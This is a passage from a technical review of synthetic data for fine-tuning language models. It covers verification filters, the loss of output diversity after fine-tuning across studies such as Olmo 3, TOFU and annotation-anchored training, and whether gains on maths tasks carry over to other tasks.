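Base models, which have had no instruction training, are another source of variety. Their output is usually more varied than that of instruction-tuned models, but they follow instructions poorly. *BARE* (Zhu, Asawa and colleagues, 2025) combines the two kinds of model. A base model drafts a new problem and solution from three example problems, and an instruction-tuned model then corrects the draft without changing its theme. In one draft, 45 children had to travel in buses that held 23 each, and the solution was to rent one bus and put the remaining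 22 children in a school van. The second model ruled out the van and corrected the answer to two buses.

On school maths problems, the average cosine similarity between examples was 0.313 for the base version of Llama 3.1 70B and 0.421 for the instruction-tuned version, although the base model had a lower sampling temperature. Refinement left the similarity almost unchanged. Zhu, Asawa and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on 1,000 examples from each source and tested it on 500 problems from GSM8K:

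| Drafts from | Refined by | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | | 21.8% |
| Llama 70B, instruction-tuned | | 17.8% |
| Llama 70B, base | | 22.4% |
| GPT-4o | | 22.4% |
| People (GSM8K training set) | | 26.6% |
| Llama 70B, instruction-tuned | Llama 70B, instruction-tuned | 25.4% |
| Llama 70B, base | Llama 70B, instruction-tuned | 29.8% |
| Llama 70B, instruction-tuned | GPT-4o | 30.8% |
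| Llama 70B, base | GPT-4o | 35.8% |

The best synthetic set beat the human one by nine points, well beyond the sampling error of about two points on each figure. But most of the improvement came from refinement. Using Llama to refine the instruction-tuned model's drafts added 7.6 points, and switching to base-model drafts added another 4.4. So correcting the examples mattered at least as much as varying them.

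The advantage of base-model drafts also depends on having few examples to start from. Data from the instruction-tuned model improved with more human-written seed problems, and the two methods converged at about 100 seeds. On two other tasks, answering questions from documents and predicting the output of programs, the 70B models did no better with BARE than with the instruction-tuned model alone.

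### How checking prevents degradation

A model often generates a correct answer but assigns a higher probability to a wrong one. In *Beyond Model Collapse*, Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues trained a small model to compute the eigenvalues of matrices. When it generated 50 candidate answers to each problem, at least one was within 1% of the truth for 60.4% of the problems. The candidate to which the model assigned the highest probability was that accurate for only 19.2%. Selecting answers with an outside check can therefore yield much better training data than selecting them by the model's own probabilities.

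They also work out how good the check has to be. Let *p* be the fraction of generated answers that are wrong, φ the probability that the checker keeps a right answer and ψ the probability that it keeps a wrong one. The kept data contain right and wrong answers in the proportions (1 − *p*)φ and *p*ψ, so right answers are in the majority if:

$$p < p_\star = \frac{1}{1+\psi/\phi}$$

Suppose that 60 of 100 answers are wrong. Without a check, φ and ψ are both 1, so *p*⋆ is 0.5, which is below the error rate of 0.6. If a checker keeps 90% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones, *p*⋆ rises to 0.75, which is above that error rate. The training set has 36 right answers and 18 wrong ones.

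For a simple task with two possible labels and unlimited data, Feng and colleagues prove that the student reaches 100% accuracy if *p* is below this threshold and 0% if it is above. The change is less abrupt in real training, but the result still explains why an imperfect checker can be enough if it rejects wrong answers much more often than right ones.

In the eigenvalue experiment, a model trained on ten million unchecked answers did worse than the model that generated them, although the generator was trained on only 200,000 examples. Keeping only the answers within 1% of the correct value nearly doubled accuracy.

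They found something similar with news summaries, where there is no single right answer. They trained Llama 2 7B on an eighth of a collection of 307,000 articles with human summaries, then used it to summarise the whole collection. A new model trained on the best eighth of these synthetic summaries scored higher than one trained on every human summary.

The result from Feng and colleagues is weaker evidence against human data than it appears. They chose the best summaries by word overlap with the human ones, and scored the final models the same way. The selection therefore used human summaries for the entire collection and favoured what the test measured. Checking can reduce the need for human writing in the training set, but here it relied on human writing as a reference.

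Without that reference, choosing a checker was harder. Llama 3 wrote better summaries than Llama 2, but using it to select Llama 2's summaries worked no better than selecting at random. Selecting summaries with low perplexity under Llama 2 itself produced a model that beat the generator. Feng and colleagues suggest that this method favoured examples that were easy to learn. Favouring such examples can improve an average score, but it can also narrow the dataset.

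### How filters narrow a dataset

Suppose half the problems in a set are easy and half are hard, and a teacher gets 90% of the easy ones right but only 30% of the hard ones. If the developer keeps only the correct answers, easy problems make up 75% of the new set, so the student gets less practice on the problems the teacher most often got wrong.

*FaithLens* (2025), which trains a model to detect claims that a document doesn't support, describes this problem and addresses it by grouping similar examples and preserving variety across the groups. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) reaches a related result for linear regression, where checking affects how many examples remain and how widely their inputs vary, as well as the error in the accepted answers.

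A strict check can also remove correct but unusual answers. *Verification Limits Code LLM Training* (2025) finds that rigid filtering by automated tests discards valuable programs, while training without any check lets poor ones dominate. A larger and more detailed set of tests allows the filter to be less strict and keep more unconventional solutions.

Filtering can bring little benefit when most of the data are already good. *Terminal-Universe* (2026) trains models to carry out tasks on a computer's command line. On one set of tasks, removing failed attempts cut the data from 35,100 records to 25,400 and barely changed the score, from 56.0 to 56.4. On a harder set, it halved the data and raised the score from 53.2 to 55.4. Each score has a spread of two to three points, so even the larger difference is not conclusive, but models trained on the filtered data did at least as well with fewer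 records.

The *K2-Horizon* developers (November 2026) chose not to verify most of their synthetic pretraining data, which comes to about ten trillion tokens. They don't compare maths solutions with reference answers or run the generated programs. They argue that a solution with a wrong final answer may still contain thousands of tokens of valid steps and notation, so a strict filter would discard useful text and reduce diversity. They do remove defects that spoil many tokens at once, such as endless loops and unfinished answers.

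The developers focused on varying the prompts. Each programming task combines one of 1,304 algorithms and data structures, a piece of real code, and random settings such as difficulty, application and how vaguely the user describes the problem. The settings have 50.3 million combinations, which gives about 66 billion possible pairings of concept and settings, before counting the variety added by the real code. The developers measured the variety of the resulting data by compressing it, since repetitive text compresses to a smaller size. Their final datasets compressed about as much as natural web text and code.

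This argument is weaker for fine-tuning. Fine-tuning sets are far smaller, so each wrong answer has more effect, and their purpose is to teach the model which answers to give. K2-Horizon's developers themselves use automatic verifiers in later training, when they reward the model for success.

Developers can also filter for correctness and variety together. *SPARQ* (2025), which generates reasoning problems, finds that selecting for quality helps on tests resembling the training data and selecting for diversity helps on unfamiliar ones. Selecting for both worked best on both kinds of test at nearly every dataset size. However, in *Data-Efficient Curation for Multimodal Reasoning under Fixed Training Protocols* (2026), which covers models that reason about images as well as text, selecting examples by difficulty alone gave a score of 46.4 on one dataset, and adding a rule to vary the topics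 lowered it to 44.4.

### Seven levels of diversity

The most direct test of variety comes from Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in LLM-generated Data*. They made synthetic datasets at seven levels of diversity and fine-tuned models with 124 million, 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on each. For a task of answering questions about long documents, they lowered diversity by replacing some of the questions with paraphrases of others. For a task of completing short stories, they raised it by giving the teacher more topics. They measured diversity by the proportion of five-word sequences that were distinct, and performance by the loss on human-written test examples.

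In the main experiment, more diverse synthetic data produced better models on both tasks. But every synthetic dataset produced a worse model than a human dataset of similar size. The synthetic question sets were all less diverse than the human one, which could explain their results. The results for stories are harder to explain, because the most diverse synthetic sets were more varied than the human stories.

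Zhu, Lin and colleagues attribute this to a distribution shift, meaning that the synthetic stories were varied but differed in kind from human ones. They estimated the KL divergence between the synthetic and human data to be at most 0.011 for the questions but between 2.45 and 3.02 for the stories. Adding topics made the stories more varied but less like the human ones, and the most diverse set was the furthest away.

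Mixing human and synthetic data gave similar results. Replacing human examples with synthetic ones lowered performance, even when only 10% of the examples were synthetic. Adding synthetic questions to about 2,200 human ones improved performance, although the 1-billion-parameter model got worse again once about 80% of the examples were synthetic. The less diverse synthetic questions helped more here. Adding synthetic stories to 2,000 human ones gradually made the models worse.

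The test probably exaggerates the advantage of human data, because loss on human text also depends on style. The results show that variety alone doesn't make a model better at predicting human writing, but they are weaker evidence of whether people would find its output worse.

### Varied synthetic data that trained worse models

In experiments by Ashok and May on fact-checking and question answering, the synthetic sets had fewer duplicates than the human ones on five of eight datasets, yet training on synthetic data alone gave worse results on all eight. On one fact-checking dataset, 20% of the human claims were duplicates, compared with under 6% of the synthetic ones. The synthetic questions and answers also drew on more varied parts of the source texts. The synthetic data were more varied by these measures, so a lack of variety cannot fully explain the worse results.

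The result rules out the simplest version of the third view, that developers only need to make the data diverse. It is weaker evidence against the claim that the data must be both varied and correct. A model wrote the labels and answers as well as the claims and questions, and Ashok and May judged the quality of the data by its diversity, so wrong labels may explain some of the gap.

Counting duplicates also does not show how much the examples reword their source texts, which matters for these tasks. The synthetic examples shared more phrases with the source texts than the examples people wrote. A student model trained on the synthetic examples could learn to look for matching words, which would fail when a person asks about the same fact in different terms. A developer could ask the teacher model to rephrase more, but would first have to notice that the rephrasing was missing.

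## Does the narrowing come from the data or from fine-tuning itself?

Fine-tuned models usually give more uniform answers than the pretrained models they started from, and there are three possible causes. If the cause is model-written text, fine-tuning on human answers should preserve more variety. If the cause is narrow data, a varied synthetic set should preserve as much variety as an equally varied human one. The training method may also narrow a model whatever the data, in which case better data would help only a little.

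### Three ways of training Olmo 3

The developers of Olmo 3 released the model after every training stage, which let Karouzos and colleagues measure at which stages variety disappears. They compared 13 seven-billion-parameter versions on 15 tasks that included summaries, programming, maths, stories and questions about contested values. They sampled 16 answers to each prompt and removed any written reasoning before measuring how much the answers differed.

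The versions belong to three lines with the same base model. In the reasoning line, SFT used answers with written reasoning from two teachers, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. In the multi-source line, SFT used a similar number of answers without the reasoning, drawn from a wider range of models, including three versions of GPT. Both lines then went through preference training, which raises the probability of the better answer in a pair relative to the worse one, and finally reinforcement learning. The third line applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model.

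The table gives the change in mean cosine distance at each stage as a percentage of the base model's value, averaged over the 15 tasks.

| Line | SFT | Preference training | Reinforcement learning | Diversity kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning (two teachers) | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Multi-source | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| Reinforcement learning only | | | −7 | 93% |

The two training lines that included SFT lost response diversity at different stages but ended at nearly the same level. The Vendi Score, which estimates the effective number of distinct answers, was about 3.4 for 16 answers from the base model and about 1.8 for 16 answers from either final model.

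Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference after SFT to the breadth of the data. The multi-source model's responses were more varied than the reasoning model's on 13 of the 15 tasks, but not all of the extra variety was useful. On one set of news summaries, the multi-source model had a mean cosine distance of 0.22, compared with 0.08 for the reasoning model. A judge model chose the multi-source model's summaries over the reference 20% of the time, compared with 97% for the reasoning model and 48% for the base model.

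The 93% figure for reinforcement learning alone should also be treated with caution, because most of these models had learned little. Their first-attempt accuracy on GSM8K maths problems was between 50% and 61%, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for the final reasoning model. One version that trained longer on programming improved greatly, solving two thirds of the HumanEval problems on the first attempt. Its programs were as varied overall as the base model's, but its correct programs were less varied, with a mean cosine distance of 0.07 compared with 0.12.

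### Fewer wrong answers or fewer kinds of right answer

A model can become less varied simply because it stops making mistakes. To separate this from a narrowing of the correct answers, Karouzos and colleagues measured diversity twice on six tasks with checkable answers, once among all 16 answers and once among the correct ones. If *D*_all and *D*_correct are the two values, the share of the fall that is genuine narrowing is:

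$$\text{genuine share}=\frac{D_{\text{correct}}^{\text{base}}-D_{\text{correct}}^{\text{tuned}}}{D_{\text{all}}^{\text{base}}-D_{\text{all}}^{\text{tuned}}}$$

On GSM8K, for example, diversity fell by 0.094 among all answers and by 0.061 among correct answers between the base model and the final multi-source model. About 65% of the overall fall was therefore narrowing among correct answers, and the rest came from removing wrong answers.

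| Task | All answers, base → tuned | Correct answers, base → tuned | Genuine share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following explicit instructions (IFEval) | 0.349 → 0.154 | 0.333 → 0.155 | 91% |
| Competition algebra | 0.146 → 0.057 | 0.119 → 0.057 | 70% |
| School maths (GSM8K) | 0.172 → 0.078 | 0.135 → 0.074 | 65% |
| Short programs (MBPP) | 0.291 → 0.069 | 0.196 → 0.058 | 62% |
| Competition geometry | 0.198 → 0.101 | 0.145 → 0.087 | 60% |
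| Short programs (HumanEval) | 0.411 → 0.093 | 0.123 → 0.091 | 10% |

Karouzos and colleagues quote lower shares for some tasks, including 83% for IFEval and 38% for MBPP. The MBPP figure may be a mistake, since 38% is the share due to removing wrong answers when calculated from the table's averages. The shares are approximate because the base model's correct answers come mostly from easier problems.

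The two programming tasks give very different results, so a fall in diversity can mean different things even within programming. The split cannot be calculated for stories and contested questions, where a loss of variety matters most, because they have no correct answers to separate out.

### Turning off the written reasoning

Karouzos and colleagues tested whether the reasoning models give uniform answers because they reason in the same way before every answer. They inserted an empty reasoning section at the start of each response, which made the models answer immediately. They report that this did not restore diversity on any task, and conclude that the narrowing is in the models' weights rather than in the format of their output.

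Their own results contain three exceptions, all of them summarising tasks. The summaries became much more varied without reasoning, but also worse:

| Summaries of | Diversity with reasoning | Diversity without | Win rate with reasoning | Win rate without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit posts (TL;DR) | 0.161 | 0.323 | 38% | 13% |
| News (CNN/DailyMail) | 0.091 | 0.220 | 98% | 50% |
| News (XSum) | 0.092 | 0.167 | 96% | 74% |

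On the other 12 tasks, the final reasoning model had an average diversity of 0.118 both with and without reasoning. During SFT, the model learned which final answers to give as well as how to reason towards them, so removing the reasoning left it with the same narrow set of answers and made it less able to reach the right one. Accuracy fell by 18 points on GSM8K and by 32 on HumanEval.

This narrowness makes voting over several answers less useful. Without its reasoning, the model solved about 49% of the algebra problems on the first attempt, the same as a version trained only with reinforcement learning on maths. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised accuracy by 7 points for the first model and by 15 for the second, whose correct answers were about twice as varied. Samples that follow the same method tend to share mistakes, so a vote among them corrects fewer errors.

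The test does not show that reasoning data is harmless. Developers trained these models to reason before answering, so answering immediately differs from what they were trained to do. SFT on reasoning traces could also still have narrowed the answers during training.

### Confounds in the Olmo comparison

The multi-source line's SFT started from the reasoning model, not the base model. The reasoning model had only 38% of the base model's diversity, and this second round of SFT raised that to 62%. This is good evidence that SFT doesn't always narrow a model, but it doesn't show what the multi-source data would have done to the base model. Retraining an already narrowed model might increase diversity for reasons unrelated to the number of sources.

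The two SFT sets also differed in more than their sources, since the multi-source set left out the reasoning and added examples of calling software functions. Karouzos and colleagues suggest, based on the shared endpoint, that the data determines how quickly a model reaches a floor but not how low the floor is. However, both lines used the same preference-training prompts and the same kind of reinforcement learning, so this later training may have brought them to the same level.

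The most important gap is that no model line was trained on human answers alone. Models wrote nearly all the answers in both SFT sets, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of synthetic text from that of narrow text. Schaffelder and Gatt included a human-data control but sampled only one answer per prompt.

### Fine-tuning on human answers

Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) provide some of the missing evidence in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*. They fine-tuned four small instruction-following models on human answers to three large opinion surveys. Many people answer each survey question, so one can compare the spread of a model's answers with the spread of human answers.

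They used the collision probability, the chance that two independent answers are the same. If answer *a* has probability *p*_a:

$$C(p)=\sum_a p_a^2 \qquad\qquad R=\frac{C(\text{model})}{C(\text{people})}$$

Suppose people choose four options with frequencies of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, while the model's probabilities are 80%, 10%, 10% and 0%. The collision probabilities are 0.30 for people and 0.66 for the model, so *R* is 2.2. The model is less varied than people when *R* is above 1 and more varied when it is below 1.

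Before fine-tuning, three of the four models had median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. After fine-tuning on more than about 3,000 examples, every model was within 10% of the human level on every survey. Fine-tuning on human answers therefore made three narrow models more varied.

Small training sets could do the opposite. One model, Qwen3.5-2B, began close to the human level on a survey of American adults, but early in training its ratio rose to 2.2 before recovering. Skobelev and colleagues explain this by splitting the expected gap into three terms. Let *q* be the fitted model's probabilities and *b* the difference between their average over many training runs and the true probabilities *p*:

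$$\mathbb{E}[C(q)]-C(p)=\underbrace{\mathrm{Var}(q)}_{\geq 0}+\underbrace{\lVert b\rVert^2}_{\geq 0}+2\,p\cdot b$$

Here Var(*q*) is the variance of each answer's probability between training runs, summed over the answers. Suppose people split evenly between two answers. If half the training runs produce a model that answers 70/30 and the other half one that answers 30/70, the models are right on average, but each has a collision probability of 0.58 instead of 0.50. Random error in a small dataset thus tends to narrow a model even when the data is representative. The last term can be negative, though, so a small dataset can also leave a model too varied.

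They also prove that the gap must disappear as the model approaches the distribution of its training data:

$$|C(p)-C(q)|\leq\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)}$$

With enough training, the variety of a model's responses approaches that of its training data, whether the data came from many people or a single repetitive teacher model.

Fine-tuning the same four models on programs that people had submitted for coding problems moved the structural variety of the models' own programs towards the human level. Variety fell in the two models that before training had written more varied programs than people, and rose in the two that had written less varied ones.

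These experiments show that SFT on human answers does not always narrow a model, but they differ from ordinary instruction tuning. The survey answers were choices from a short list, and all four models had already been instruction-tuned. A typical instruction dataset also has only one answer per prompt, so it contains much less information about how widely good answers can vary.

### When a closer fit means less variety

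Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) seem at first to have found the opposite in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*. They asked models for stories beginning "Once upon a time", had a judge model describe each story with one word for each of eight attributes, such as location and genre, and measured variety as the average entropy of those words. The better a model predicted held-out examples from its fine-tuning set, the less varied its stories were. Adding more fine-tuning examples reduced variety further.

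In both studies, more training brought the model closer to its data. The two results are consistent if the effect on diversity depends on whether that data is more or less varied than the model's current answers. The survey answers were more varied than those of most starting models, whereas the instruction set used by Springer and colleagues apparently offered a narrower choice of stories than pretraining did. That set, the Tulu 3 mixture, contains both human and synthetic examples, so the loss of variety cannot be attributed to either type specifically.

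Springer and colleagues then varied the data directly. From SimpleStories, a collection of two million short stories that GPT-4o mini wrote to given specifications, they built training sets of about 200,000 stories each, divided equally among 5, 14 or 48 topics. After standard SFT, the variety of topics in a model's stories followed the variety in its training set. The same happened when they varied the personas in which GPT-4o mini had written the stories. Because GPT-4o mini wrote all the training stories and the training method stayed the same, this is clear evidence that a dataset's composition matters in its own right.

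They also report that larger models narrow more. Among the public Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models, larger base models wrote more varied stories, but larger instruction-following versions wrote less varied ones. Asking the models for ideas first, or for many different stories at once, did not close the gap. A larger model can fit a narrow dataset more closely, which would explain the pattern. But the developers also used preference training, so SFT may not be responsible for all of the narrowing.

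### Separating what a model says from how it says it

Springer and colleagues describe a response as the result of two choices. The model first settles on the content *z*, such as a story about a merchant in Baghdad, and then on the words *y* that express it. For a prompt *x*:

$$P(y\mid x)=\sum_z R(z\mid x)\,Q(y\mid x,z)$$

*R* is the distribution of content, and *Q* is the distribution of wording for given content. Developers usually want fine-tuning to improve *Q*, so that the model writes clearly and does what the user asked, but standard SFT also changes *R*. If the pretrained model would choose among four settings equally often, but 85% of the fine-tuning stories take place in a village, the model learns to write better stories and to set most of them in a village.

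Their method, annotation-anchored training, tries to keep *R* from pretraining while taking *Q* from fine-tuning:

1. During pretraining, a language model adds short tags to each passage, giving details such as its topic, location and characters. The new model learns to predict both the tags and the text.
2. During fine-tuning, the same kind of tags stand between the prompt and the response. Training ignores the loss on the tags, so the model learns how to write a response that fits them without learning which tags are common in the fine-tuning set.
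3. In use, the model generates tags for the user's prompt and then a response based on them. The user sees only the response.

They pretrained models of three sizes in both the standard way and with tags. The table gives the average entropy of the story attributes:

| | 0.6 billion parameters | 1 billion | 2.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard base model | 8.24 | 8.47 | 8.56 |
| After standard SFT | 6.86 | 6.64 | 6.88 |
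| After annotation-anchored training | 7.87 | 7.67 | 8.30 |

At the largest model size, standard SFT reduced entropy by 1.68 points and annotation-anchored training reduced it by 0.26, about six times less. The advantage was smaller for the other two models, at 3.7 and 2.3 times. Average accuracy on nine standard benchmarks was almost the same for both methods. A judge model also rated stories from the annotation-anchored models as more varied at the same level of quality.

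Most developers could not add this method to an existing model. When Springer and colleagues used the tags only in fine-tuning, a model with one billion parameters scored 7.06. Its improvement over standard SFT was about two fifths of that from the full method, which also uses the tags in pretraining. Tagging the pretraining text took about three days on a machine with eight processors, compared with two days to pretrain the largest model, although the same tags can be used for models of any size.

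The results still help identify the cause. With the same fine-tuning responses, a model lost much less variety when training could not change its choice of content. Most of the variety lost to a narrow fine-tuning set is therefore due to the part of the training signal that changes this choice, which a developer can, in principle, remove.

### The same data with a different loss

Changing the loss is a simpler way to test the training method. In *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026) fine-tuned several models on the synthetic Alpaca dataset with the standard loss and with alternatives, including their own TOFU loss.

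TOFU makes two changes. The first calculates the loss from a sharpened copy of the model's probabilities. If the model gives the correct token 80% and an alternative 20%, sharpening with a temperature of 0.7 raises the 80% to about 88%, so the upward pull on the correct token is 0.12 instead of 0.20. The pull weakens sooner in training, which leaves more probability on the alternative. The second change gives more weight to tokens the model predicts poorly, so that common patterns in the dataset do not dominate rare ones.

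The table gives Self-BLEU for three models with no earlier instruction training. Higher values mean answers to the same prompt share more wording.

| Model | Task | Before SFT | Standard loss | TOFU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 12B | Stories | 11.4 | 22.5 | 12.7 |
| | Short instructions | 12.7 | 44.5 | 21.2 |
| OLMo 2 13B | Stories | 12.3 | 24.5 | 11.9 |
| | Short instructions | 13.9 | 45.0 | 21.3 |
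| Pythia 12B | Stories | 9.3 | 23.8 | 10.8 |
| | Short instructions | 8.4 | 35.9 | 16.1 |

The standard loss roughly doubled the overlap between stories, and TOFU avoided nearly all of that increase. On short instructions, TOFU avoided about three quarters of the increase. A judge model rated the TOFU models' answers only 0.1 to 0.3 points lower on a five-point scale than those of the standard-loss models, and higher than those of the base models. Both losses were applied to the same data, so much of the extra repetition came from the standard loss.

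Self-BLEU measures only shared wording, but TOFU also produced the most varied answers on NoveltyBench, which counts answers with different content. Part of the gain may resemble the effect of sampling from an ordinary fine-tuned model at a higher temperature, because TOFU's sharpened loss leaves the model's own probabilities flatter.

### The gap before fine-tuning

The output of pretrained models is already slightly less varied than the text they learned from. Wu and Farnia (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?*, tested three families of models with public training data. They gave the models openings of three to five tokens from that data and compared the continuations with the next two to four tokens of the real text.

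Their measure is conditional entropy, the uncertainty about the continuation *Y* that remains once the opening *X* is known:

$$H(Y\mid X)=H(X,Y)-H(X)$$

This form is useful because each opening needs only one real continuation. Both entropies are calculated from similarities between embeddings, as in the Vendi Score. The exponential of their difference gives an effective number of outputs.

| Model | Training text | Model, plain sampling | Gap | Model, always the most probable token |
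|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo | 338.6 | 297.3 | 12% | 218.9 |
| Pythia | 262.6 | 241.8 | 8% | 176.4 |
| GPT-Neo | 260.0 | 238.5 | 8% | 179.4 |

Always choosing the most probable token made the gap about three to four times as large. The gap shrank with longer openings. With a 32-token opening and a 16-token continuation, plain sampling gave only about 1.5% fewer effective outputs than the training text.

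A different check also suggests that the gap is small. If a model's predictions were too narrow, its surprisal on real text would be higher than its own probabilities imply. *Self-similar Organization of Information in Language* (2026) found that models' surprisal was only 0–4% higher.

These percentages can't be subtracted from the 62% loss in Olmo 3, because they use different measures. But they make it unlikely that a pretrained model's failure to match human variety explains most of the narrowing after SFT.

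### How much to blame each cause

The evidence that synthetic origin has a separate effect is weak. Answers produced by plain sampling from a pretrained model would probably be only slightly less varied than human text. But most teacher models are fine-tuned and have already lost much of their variety, and developers often sample them at low temperatures. Synthetic origin therefore matters mainly because it makes a narrow dataset more likely.

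Narrow composition has stronger support as a cause, because changing it in the SimpleStories experiment changed the output while the author and the method stayed fixed. The 24-point difference between the two Olmo lines after SFT also supports this explanation, but confounds make it a poor estimate of the size of the effect. The training method has a large separate effect, as the TOFU results show. Preference training also removed a further 23 points in the multi-source line.

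These contributions do not add up to 100%, because they depend on each other. Standard SFT reproduces the spread of its training data, so it does little harm when the dataset is large and varied but a lot when it is narrow. A loss that protects variety can help most when the data is narrow.

To separate the causes, a researcher could fine-tune one base model on four sets of answers to the same prompts: narrow human, varied human, narrow synthetic and varied synthetic. The narrow human set might come from two writers and the varied one from several hundred, while the synthetic sets might come from one teacher model and from many. Each prompt would need several answers, and the human and synthetic sets at each level would have to match in measured diversity, length and quality. Training on each set with both the standard loss and a loss such as TOFU would produce eight models, and repeating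 the experiment with small and large sets would show the effect of sampling error. If human and synthetic sets of equal variety produced models with equally varied responses, developers could stop treating human or synthetic authorship as a cause of narrowing and measure the variety of the answers instead.

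## Do gains on the target task carry over to other tasks?

When fine-tuning on synthetic data raises a model's score on the target task, the model may have learned a skill it can use on other tasks, or only something that helps on that test. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on synthetic maths problems, and its accuracy on a maths benchmark rises by five points. If the model has become better at planning a calculation, it should also do better on physics problems. But the gain could also come from learning to set out answers in the benchmark's format, making fewer slips on the kinds of problem it could already mostly solve, or learning a method that works only on problems built like those in the training set.

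Human-written data can produce the same narrow gains, but the usual ways of generating synthetic data make them more likely. One prompt template can produce thousands of examples with the same layout. A model asked for new problems tends to write ones it can already solve. A developer who wants to pass a test can easily generate thousands of examples that resemble its questions.

### Learning the format

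Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) provide early evidence on format in *Unveiling the Flaws*. They added the synthetic data during pretraining, so their results bear on fine-tuning only indirectly. They trained a two-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens, then continued its pretraining on another 300 billion. About 2% of the new tokens were question-and-answer pairs that GPT-4 had written from web pages, books and other texts. They then fine-tuned the earlier and later versions on the same instruction data.

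The question-and-answer pairs had a uniform layout and contained words such as "question", "answer" and "summary" unusually often. After the extra pretraining, the model's perplexity on two instruction datasets shifted and became less varied between examples. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that the model had overfitted to the pattern of the synthetic text.

The table shows scores after fine-tuning. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. FollowBench uses instructions with several conditions, and its strict score counts only answers that meet all of them. In MT-Bench, a judge model rates conversations on a ten-point scale.

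| Training before SFT | MMLU | GSM8K | FollowBench (strict) | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original pretraining | 41.6 | 14.3 | 27.6 | 5.45 |
| Plus 300 billion tokens, 2% synthetic | 49.1 | 22.2 | 24.0 | 5.39 |
| Plus a further 300 billion natural tokens | 47.1 | 22.4 | 25.2 | 5.43 |
| Unlearning instead of the further natural tokens | 48.8 | 22.0 | 27.9 | 5.85 |

The extra pretraining improved knowledge and maths but made the model worse at following detailed instructions. The strict score fell by a modest 3.6 points, and the MT-Bench score barely fell. The experiment has no chat model whose extra pretraining used only natural text, so some of the decline might have happened without the synthetic pairs. The third row is evidence against this, because more natural text raised the strict score slightly. Question-and-answer pairs with varied layouts would have been a better test of whether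 uniformity caused the decline.

A second run came closer to the usual fine-tuning question because its synthetic data was written for one task. Model-written solutions to GSM8K problems made up 2% of the extra pretraining data. After SFT, the model with the extra pretraining scored higher on GSM8K than the model without it (43.1% compared with 34.3%), but lower on the strict FollowBench measure (25.1 compared with 27.3).

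### Unlearning the format

To undo the damage, Chen and colleagues trained the model to make the synthetic text less probable. If *p*_t is the model's probability for token *t* of that text, the forgetting loss is:

$$L_{\text{forget}} = -\sum_t \log(1-p_t)$$

A token with a probability of 0.9 contributes 2.30 to this loss, and one with a probability of 0.1 contributes 0.11. Training therefore acts mainly on the tokens that the model predicts most confidently, which presumably include the repeated layout. The loss can't fall below zero. The more common method reverses the sign of the ordinary loss, and the reversed loss has no lower limit, so training can keep pushing probabilities down until the model breaks.

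Two further loss terms protect the model's other abilities. One is the ordinary loss on natural text from the earlier training, and the other penalises changes in the model's predictions on that text. Each has a weight of 1, compared with 0.01 for the forgetting loss.

Unlearning on one billion tokens of the synthetic pairs restored the ability to follow instructions, which 300 billion tokens of natural text had only partly restored. The average score on six benchmarks, measured before SFT, fell from 32.7 to 32.3, compared with a drop to 19.8 under the sign-reversal method. Accuracy on GSM8K fell from 16.6% to 11.5% during unlearning, but almost none of this loss remained after SFT (see table). The model had probably lost a way of setting out its answers, which fine-tuning could easily teach again.

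The model was small and weak by current standards, so we can infer little from the size of these effects about a model trained in 2026. A more recent experiment shows that formats can still interfere with each other, even within one subject. Cao, Zhang and Bloem (2026), in *Fusion Training for Mathematical Generalization in Large Language Models*, fine-tuned Qwen3 models to answer maths problems in two modes, one with long reasoning and one with short solutions. They kept 1,500 long examples in every training set and added between 375 and 6,000 short ones. Adding more short solutions lowered accuracy in the long-reasoning mode.

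In that experiment, people wrote the short solutions, which came from GSM8K, and DeepSeek R1 wrote the long ones. Human-written examples therefore interfered with a skill the fine-tuned model was learning from synthetic ones. The long solutions also answered much harder problems, so Cao and colleagues cannot fully separate the effect of format from that of difficulty. Alternating the two kinds of example during training gave the best average accuracy in both modes, which suggests developers can reduce the interference without removing either format.

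### Practising what the model already does well

A model's average score can stay the same while some of its skills improve and others decline. In *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning*, Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026) looked for such changes in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They had a language model tag each GSM8K problem with the skills it requires, such as algebra or working with money. They then compared which problems Llama solved before and after several rounds of training that included synthetic data.

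To turn these results into a profile of skills, they used DINA, a statistical model from educational testing. DINA assumes that a student can properly solve a problem only after mastering every skill it requires, but allows for slips and lucky guesses:

$$P(\text{correct})=\begin{cases}1-s & \text{if the student has mastered every required skill}\\ g & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Luo and colleagues set both the slip rate *s* and the guess rate *g* to 10%. After training, several strong skills, including handling data and money, became stronger, while weak ones such as algebra and scheduling became weaker, which they call a polarisation of competence. After five rounds of training on data generated the same way, the model's overall accuracy on GSM8K was almost unchanged, at 78.0% compared with 78.3% before training. Profiles for competition maths, physics and graduate-level science showed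 a similar pattern, though some weak skills in those profiles failed to improve rather than getting worse.

The method probably exaggerates the size of these changes. If ten problems all require the same single skill, and the starting probability that the model has mastered it is 50%, DINA raises that probability to 99% when the model solves six problems and lowers it to 1% when it solves four. A modest change in accuracy can therefore look like the gain or loss of a whole skill. Luo and colleagues describe the profiles as a heuristic for choosing what data to generate, and no human expert checked the skill tags. They profiled only the original model and the one trained with synthetic data, so training on human problems alone might have a similar effect.

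An earlier experiment found no such polarisation. Zhang and Pavlick (2025), in *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?*, trained Llama-2-7B to judge whether one sentence implies another. Models often learn shortcuts on this task, such as answering yes whenever the two sentences share most of their words. This fails on pairs like "The lawyer was thanked by the judge" and "The lawyer thanked the judge". Zhang and Pavlick expected synthetic data to increase the model's reliance on these shortcuts, but it neither increased nor reliably reduced it.

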